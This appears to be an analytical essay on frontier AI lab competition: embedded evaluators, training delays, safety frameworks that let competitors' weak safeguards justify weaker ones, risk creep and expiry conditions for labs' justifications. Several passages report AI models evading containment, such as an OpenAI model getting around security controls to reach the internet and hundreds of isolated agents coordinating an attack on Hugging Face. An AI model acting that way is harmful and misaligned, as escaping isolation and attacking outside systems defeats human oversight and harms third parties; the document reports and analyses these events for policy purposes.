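OpenAI delivered a narrower arrangement than Anthropic's. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes the results of its own risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators work at Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI instead set up separate projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's project is six weeks long (*Announcing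 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He adds that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention the promise.

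Anthropic's version has limits too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. A larger field plausibly does reduce a lab's influence here, because each capable rival gives the lab another reason to keep the evidence secret.

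### The reply to Anthropic's training delay

Hours after Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, Altman and Brockman published an essay. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They also wanted companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate as models pass each new level of ability. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They didn't explain how anyone would enforce this.

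The speed of the reply suggests that Anthropic influenced when it came, but the ideas were already in development. InfoQ reports that OpenAI had published a new safety framework on 18 November and its chief scientist had proposed a common measure of ability four days later.

OpenAI had also paused, and it did so before Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. This is much better evidence of an autumn slowdown than the forum comment described earlier. The order of the delays also means that Anthropic's can't have inspired OpenAI's. If one lab copied the other, it was Anthropic, although Amodei gave different reasons.

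Altman and Brockman offered principles for the industry but no matching delay. Rivals seem to find it easier to copy a document or invite in an evaluator than to give up six weeks of training.

### Whether numbers or rank matter more

These cases don't fit the idea that a lab's influence falls in proportion to the number of labs. OpenAI took about three months to follow Anthropic's safety policy in 2023 and about two to follow its pledge on evaluators in 2026, though the number of large-model developers had grown roughly fivefold in between. Two cases can't establish a trend, and public pressure was much greater in 2026. But if Anthropic had lost 80 per cent of its influence over its closest rival, as a proportional fall would imply, the loss should have been visible.

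The influence that can be credited to one lab can fall faster than the number of labs rises if the new labs would have come up with the same practice themselves. Whether this happens depends on the number of labs that take the lead on safety, which is still small. Anthropic's training delay probably did little to change OpenAI's thinking because OpenAI had already paused. Anthropic's evaluator pledge did more because OpenAI had made no such offer.

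A lab's influence on the others seems to depend more on being among the leaders than on being first. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in September 2023, when it published its safety policy, and OpenAI soon published a similar one. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test frontier models. He had proposed it in July, when six other labs' models outranked Google's. Amodei says a lab can still drive a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. METR introduced the idea of safety policies without building frontier models, but it needed a lab to try the idea.

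A lab can therefore defend staying close to the frontier as a way to influence its nearest rivals, but the same evidence gives it little reason to push the frontier forward. It has little influence over developers beyond those rivals, and they make up a growing share of the field, so persuading OpenAI does little to solve what Adler called the adoption problem.

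## How company safety policies take competitors into account

The first frontier safety policies based a company's safeguards mainly on what its own models could do. Several companies have since added provisions about what their competitors' models can do and how well those competitors safeguard them. Under such provisions, a company can cite a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

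These clauses depend on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that terrorists would have a 1 per cent chance each year of carrying out a catastrophic biological attack without modern AI. The models already on the market raise this to 3 per cent, and one company's new model would raise it to 3.2 per cent. The absolute risk with the new model is then 3.2 per cent. Its marginal risk is 2.2 percentage points compared with having no modern AI, but only 0.2 points compared with having just the existing models.

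In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describe four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They think it usually makes sense to measure marginal risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good data on total risk, but a company can compare two models. Other industries make similar comparisons, and one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

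Critics of using a competitor as the baseline find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they find is in virus research, where one more laboratory working on a familiar virus may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

### The wording in six companies' policies

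By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks: the twelve companies on METR's list and the Shanghai AI Lab. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

Some policies refer to competitors only indirectly, if at all. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, but its example is internet search, so it may not have had rivals' models in mind.

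Since its revision in April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has set the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer's model has reached a dangerous level of ability without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own safeguards in that area if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause in the same month as the revision.

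When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or meeting the conditions for doing so.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It published another safety framework that November.

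Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, made no comparison with competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but said it might use weaker security for a model no more capable than less secure models already available. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the September version allowed a comparison with competitors to justify a release.

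The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is more explicit. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI promised to do better than the careless developer.

When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is dangerous, it measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore can't stop a Google model from counting as dangerous, but it can reduce the safeguards the model needs.

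Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into its definition of "critical" risk. A model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. Taken literally, this test implies that if two companies each had a model that could help someone build a terrible weapon, neither model would be critical. Judging each of Parfit's two gunmen by the difference he made has the same flaw. Williams and colleagues thought it was unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

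Meta has since replaced that framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company released its Muse Spark model because safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels". That standard may still depend on competitors, although it sounds like one of absolute risk. Google DeepMind also requires risk to be acceptable, and it decides what is acceptable partly by looking at other companies' models.

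### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's policy has changed more than any of these. In September 2023 the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

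Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024. Previously, it had applied only when a bad actor was about to cause a disaster. The new version covered any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, provided that its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

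Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause was in a footnote. Many people believed that the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The promise had been conditional since 2023, and a growing field would make the condition in place by late 2024 easier to meet.

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

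Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

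Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it now recommends security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model only as a measure for the whole industry, and will not commit to it alone.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in place where the strong ones would have before.

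Anthropic has added checks on its own use of the argument. If it decides that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it has to explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

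### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of commitments for three situations. Two of the situations involve "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses that label if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace and automated research is a plausible main cause.

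The "Anthropic in the lead" situation arises when the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and such written expiry conditions are rare. The description would have fit DeepMind in 2015. In 2026, clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to find, because the leading American companies are only months apart and their best models are often private.

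The commitment under "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and delay its own work until it does. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to prevent the commitment from applying. If each relevant competitor had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard and being able to prove it, the chance that all of them would do so would be 64 per cent with two competitors and 26 per cent with six.

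Under the "General upleveling" commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it reduces the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. The commitment doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the competitor, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in the meantime. It is the only one of the three commitments that a larger field clearly strengthens, since more competitors can invent more safeguards. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, there were many safeguards to copy in 2025.

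The appendix leaves a large gap. If two rivals are about to have highly capable models and only one has strong safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. In a field of several developers, this may well be the most common situation. Since April 2026 Anthropic has added that it might pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It delayed a training run that November, so it can slow down without a binding promise, but the decision is up to the company.

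### What a company has to know before lowering its safeguards

To lower its safeguards on these grounds without making the world more dangerous, a company must correctly judge that its competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues explain how each judgement can go wrong.

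Companies struggle to assess the abilities of their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder. A company may have to rely on the competitor's publicity, which can be exaggerated, or on test results that aren't comparable with its own. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it will relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

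Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Developers keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's answers don't reveal every safeguard. Two developers can also achieve equal protection by different methods. Companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a competitor's accurately.

Even if the competitor is careless, copying it may increase the total risk. For misuse, the argument depends on criminals knowing which model is least protected and being able to switch to it easily. A would-be terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot, or be unable to set up an open-weight model. The argument also depends on two poorly protected models being no more useful than one, but one might be good at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

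The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company puts more people at risk. A second dangerous system can nearly double the risk of loss of control, like Krueger's second virus laboratory, and escaped systems might also help each other.

If a company got each judgement right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 51 per cent of the time. Its mistakes would probably lean towards weaker safeguards, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore a serious one that an honest company might seldom meet, whereas Google DeepMind's wording is less strict.

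Relaxing a safeguard could also create legal trouble, because a company that once protected people against a danger can hardly claim that it didn't foresee that danger. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a man who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its precautions alone would not have saved him, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

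### How small increases add up

When companies compare themselves with competitors, the least careful one tends to set the standard for the rest. A larger field lowers that standard. If each developer's safeguards are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, the weakest of three developers will score 25 on average, and the weakest of nine will score 10. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful developer limits how much it can weaken them, but that limit drops whenever a developer with even weaker safeguards enters the field.

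Standards can also decline without anyone behaving recklessly. The Frontier Model Forum calls this *risk creep*, according to Williams and colleagues, who compare it to the frog that supposedly doesn't notice the water getting hotter. In the earlier invented example of biological attacks, suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.25 points to the annual risk compared with the most dangerous model already available. If each new model adds 0.2 points, every release is allowed, but the total risk keeps rising.

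| Releases so far | Annual risk of an attack (%) | Added by the latest release (points) | Added since before modern AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Although every release passes the test, the risk is five times as high after twenty of them. If each developer releases two such models a year, three developers will reach that point in more than three years, and ten will reach it in one. The real increase would be less regular, because many releases only match what is already available.

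A limit set as a percentage of the existing risk would be worse. If each release could increase the risk by a tenth, twenty releases would take it from 1 per cent to 6.7 per cent, and the permitted increase would grow each time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

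The same paper warned that if companies counted the risk they expected from competitors' future systems, each might behave recklessly partly because it thought the others would. In the example, a company that expects the risk to reach 5 per cent anyway could skip the small steps and release the twentieth model immediately. Its forecast would be correct, but the release would raise the risk to that level years early.

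*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, and warns that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. The choice of which dangers to track can also let risk rise unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. If a dangerous capability became common enough, it could stop meeting that criterion while remaining just as dangerous.

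### Fixing the baseline at an earlier date

A company can avoid this drift by always comparing its models with the technology available on a fixed date. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a "pre-AI" baseline and give 2023 as an example. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They recommend that every developer state its choice, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

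The last column of the table corresponds to the fixed baseline. If the limit were 1 point above the world before modern AI, the first five releases would pass, but the sixth and any later model at least as dangerous would fail.

Anthropic has partly adopted this idea. Since May 2026, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons has depended on whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous but may consider competitors when deciding how to respond.

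If the baseline is fixed at what people could have done in 2023, estimates of it will become less reliable every year. Researchers can keep newer models away from volunteers during an experiment, but they can't make the volunteers forget what they have already learned from those models. A fixed baseline also shows when the risk has become too high, but not who should reduce it. The sixth developer in the example could object that the first five had used up the allowance, and if it held its model back, a seventh might release one anyway.

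### The case for considering competitors

Companies have a good argument for taking some account of their competitors. A strict filter on biology questions blocks some legitimate researchers as well as terrorists. If terrorists can download an equally capable model without a filter, the restriction still burdens the researchers but protects far fewer people. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They admit that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

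OpenAI and Google DeepMind reason that a safeguard may achieve little when others lack it, which in Parfit's terms would put them in a flat valley. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which would put it on a lower peak. A company in a flat valley loses little except money and customers by keeping its safeguards, so it has a weaker excuse for lowering them. Anthropic's claim would be a stronger justification, but it depends on a forecast of what rivals would do with the lead.

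Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They think the company had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to avoid pausing, which would have encouraged it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was best. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

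This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, though it also implies that the earlier promise was worth less than it appeared. Williams and Freund still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly, and they doubt that admitting high risk in a report would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports, and argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

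Apart from the moral objection in *Marginal risk is BS*, the case for comparison with competitors is strongest for misuse of abilities that anyone can already download, and weakest for loss of control, where each dangerous system adds its own risk. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the company leaves competitors out of the factors it lists for judging release safeguards, though it still compares security levels. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction and covers AI self-improvement along with weapons and hacking.

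Regulators could decide when companies may take competitors' models into account, but the European Union has done so only in part. Williams and colleagues think its code of practice lets companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own from theft. They find it much less clear whether a company may also cite a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or loss of control.

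## When a founding justification would expire

A lab's reasons for building frontier AI depend on facts that can change, such as how many rivals it has and how careful they are. An expiry condition is a stated change in the world that would end a founding justification.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on such a condition during the Second World War. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he resigned once it was clear that Germany would not. Saunders, who cites his example, thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop. He adds that the Allies could perhaps have learned sooner how far behind Germany was, so a condition is of little use unless somebody keeps checking whether it has been met.

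A usable condition is observable, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has been met. It has a set date for checking. Someone outside the lab judges it, because the lab's staff have careers and shares at stake, and the lab commits in advance to what it will do if the condition is met. For example, a lab could promise that if an outside evaluator found on 1 January 2028 that two rivals' safeguards were as good as its own, it would train no model more capable than theirs.

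There is good reason to want an outside judge. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different legal structures, and concludes that all of them settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That conclusion is too sweeping, since Anthropic delayed a training run in November and the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has formally asked for two models to wait. But a company's legal form doesn't guarantee that it will recognise when its founding justification has expired. Outside evaluators could do better if they are independent enough. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its new assessors, and anyone judging whether a lab's justification has expired would need similar ones.

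### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The best-known expiry condition is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

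The promise followed from OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI intended to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

In 2018 it was easy to imagine how this would work, because OpenAI's only close rivals were DeepMind and Google's other AI group, which had the same owner. With several near-equal rivals, the trigger is ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI has three equally capable rivals, and each of the four labs has an independent 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three rivals meet the trigger, and OpenAI has to choose which to assist. If it means building AGI first, each has only about a 24 per cent chance, so none meets it. When labs are equally capable, none can have a better-than-even chance of being first, however close AGI is.

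Assisting one rival would also leave the others racing. OpenAI named nobody to decide whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the labs are unlikely to certify one another, because OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind's leaders and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's.

Part of the condition may already hold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments, cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, rivals a few months behind probably have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still argue that none of them will build it first, or that none is careful enough to deserve its help.

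The promise is still in writing. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter, which describes its principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but pointed out that the commitment isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

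Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles and didn't mention standing aside. It said OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer stand aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website in September, when Not For Private Gain asked the company whether it stood by the promise and how it had prepared to keep it.

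Altman's version suits a crowded field better in one respect, because OpenAI can collaborate with several developers without picking a winner. But he didn't say what would trigger the collaboration or who would decide, and collaborating doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing. The change matters because OpenAI had used the old promise to reassure people. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

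For years, another condition meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison noted that this clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles.

### What others have said would make them stop

In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons for not halting AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He attached a condition only to the third, writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

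This commits Anthropic to a drastic step, but only if Anthropic itself changes its mind. Amodei didn't describe what evidence would persuade the company or when it would review the question. The belief that safe AI is possible is also very hard to disprove. Someone could think that researchers will be able to build superintelligence safely after ten more years of work, but that nobody can do it by 2028. That person would agree with Amodei and still want Anthropic to stop. A more useful condition would depend on whether Anthropic can show that its next model is safe.

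OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to setting a time limit, though only on full-speed development. As Axios reported in September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This implies that OpenAI's reasons for developing at full speed would soon expire, though "much longer" doesn't specify when.

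Limits that labs set in advance have had one real test. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing a model that reached "critical" abilities, and to write safeguards for that level before any model got there. In August 2026 it preliminarily judged that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities and paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had by then classified Astra as critical but had not added the promised safeguards to the framework.

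Employees can set their own conditions. Saunders lists warning signs such as having information withheld, losing influence over decisions, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks the safest default when these signs appear is to leave, and he left OpenAI himself after losing trust in its leaders. Staff can observe these signs much more easily than they can estimate a lab's effect on the world. But if the most careful people leave first, the lab becomes less safe and its justification expires sooner.

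### Testing the justification premise by premise

No lab has published an expiry condition for every part of its founding case, but such conditions can be derived. The periods in this table are only suggestions.

| Premise | What would end it | Indicator | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives anyway | Abstaining would delay it by years, not months | A binding limit on all capable developers, or rivals stalling without a leader to follow | No binding limit; American rivals only months apart |
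| The lab is safer than its replacement | Its nearest rival does about as well for two years | Outside evaluations, policy scores, serious incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI almost level on written policy; incidents at both |
| It stays near the frontier | It is more than six months behind for a year, or no longer needs its own frontier model for its research | Capability rankings, outsiders' access to models | Anthropic at or near the top; METR's evaluators working inside it |
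| Its influence outweighs the race pressure it adds | Rivals copy nothing costly for two years but speed up in response to its releases | Dates of policies, releases and spending | OpenAI partly copied its evaluator scheme; nobody has measured the pressure |

If the lab's case needs all four premises, it fails when any one of them does. If each premise had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding for the next five years, the whole case would have only a 41 per cent chance. A founder should therefore expect to reconsider the case, even if every premise looks fairly safe.

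The premise that AI is coming anyway is the least likely to expire, because each new developer strengthens it. A lab that would reconsider only if this premise failed will probably never have to. Saunders warns against assuming that a race is close without checking, which he calls racing one's own shadow. The best check would be to measure how fast followers can move alone, but nobody can observe that while the leaders keep releasing models. A binding international limit would be a much clearer sign that the premise had expired.

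Under the comparison with a replacement, the founding justification should expire well before the lab's safety advantage reaches zero. In the earlier model with three rivals and a race cost of 3 points, suppose each rival's chance of building a safe system rose from 10 to about 16 per cent. The newcomer's entry would then no longer lower the total risk, even though its system would still be almost twice as likely to be safe as a rival's.

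Measuring the advantage is difficult because the indicators conflict. OpenAI scored well above Google DeepMind on its written safety policy, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of those in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally failed to isolate the models properly. These incidents suggest that Anthropic is still somewhat safer than OpenAI, but they are too few for a precise comparison, and a lab that looks harder for incidents will find more.

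A lab can fall behind the frontier and catch up again. Google was outside the leading group in the summer of 2026 and briefly first in October. A condition that triggered after one bad quarter would have ended Google's case just before its recovery, so the table requires a full year. Falling behind also matters less if outsiders can do the same research. In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". METR's work inside Anthropic suggests a third possibility, studying frontier models without building any. That access depends on the lab's consent, though, and a law guaranteeing it would weaken the case for owning a frontier lab much more than voluntary access would.

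The balance between influence and race pressure is the hardest premise to test, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. The justification will hardly ever expire if critics have to show that the pressure is greater, but it may never have been valid if the lab has to show overwhelming evidence of net benefit, as Saunders wants. A lab could make the question easier to settle if, whenever it adopted a costly safeguard, it predicted which rivals would copy the safeguard and by when. If the predictions kept failing, the lab would have to stop assuming that rivals will imitate it.

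### What a lab could do when its reasons run out

A lab could stay open after its founding justification expires. Saunders thinks shutting an AGI lab and sending everyone home would be unrealistic and wouldn't help. The risk that rivals would take over the staff and chips partly supports that view. He suggests that the lab stop making its models more capable and work on products and reliability instead.

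This would keep the careful staff together and remove one competitor from the race, but it would be hard to pay for. Open-weight models have stayed within about ten months of the best closed ones, so customers could probably download something as capable as the lab's frozen model within a year. The lab could still sell support and dependable service, but it would probably earn too little to keep all its chips, and a rival could then rent the ones it gave up.

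A lab could also turn entirely to safety research, perhaps using other companies' models. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, owns a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, enough to fund a vast amount of research. But the stake is valuable because investors expect OpenAI to keep growing. The nonprofit would have to sell much of it before the company stopped competing, and announcing the plan would lower the price.

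Merging with a rival, or assisting it as the Charter describes, would reduce the number of labs racing without scattering the staff. Saunders considers OpenAI's version mostly unrealistic, and competition law is one obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American antitrust authorities might treat a joint pause as a cartel-like agreement to restrict output. Sharing sensitive information or dividing up markets could also create legal problems. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs, so he proposes legal protection for genuine safety cooperation. Regulators would probably be most willing to allow a merger between two minor developers, but that would slow the race least.

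The best response depends on which premise has failed. If a binding limit means AI is no longer coming anyway, the lab should stop along with everyone else. If a rival has become equally safe, merging with it or assisting it makes more sense, because the world loses little when one of two similar labs gives up its independence. A lab that has fallen far behind could do safety research on other companies' models. A lab whose main fault is making rivals hurry could stop advancing the frontier and continue its other work.

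### Changing reasons when the facts change

A lab can also respond by finding a new justification, and OpenAI has done this more than once. In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. OpenAI's 2018 Charter put more weight on safety and on the company's willingness to stand aside. In 2026 Altman put resisting the concentration of power first among his principles and wrote that the goal was to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured.

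Critics say that a lab that replaces each reason as it fails is moving the goalposts, because no event can then count against continuing. Defenders can reply that sensible people change their reasons when the facts change, and that a lab still using its 2015 arguments in 2026 would deserve more suspicion. Each side is right in some cases. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was out of the race, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. Ending the war was a different reason from building the bomb before Hitler did, and it needed its own defence.

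One sign that a lab is rationalising is that it reaches the same decision every time its reasons change. Suppose an honest review would recommend changing course one time in four. Five honest reviews in a row would then all recommend continuing about 24 per cent of the time, whereas a lab that always finds a reason to continue would get that result every time. Five such results should therefore roughly quadruple an observer's odds that the lab is rationalising. A decision in the other direction that sets the lab back, such as Anthropic's training delay, is evidence against rationalisation.

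Another test is whether the new reason would justify founding the lab today. OpenAI's current reason is doubtful here. At least fifteen companies have their own recent language models, and some give them away, so the public would have wide access to AI without OpenAI. Altman could reply that he is worried about superintelligence, which only a few labs are close to building, and that losing one of them would concentrate power further. That reply is reasonable, but it would no longer hold if three or four other labs were equally close and equally willing to share.

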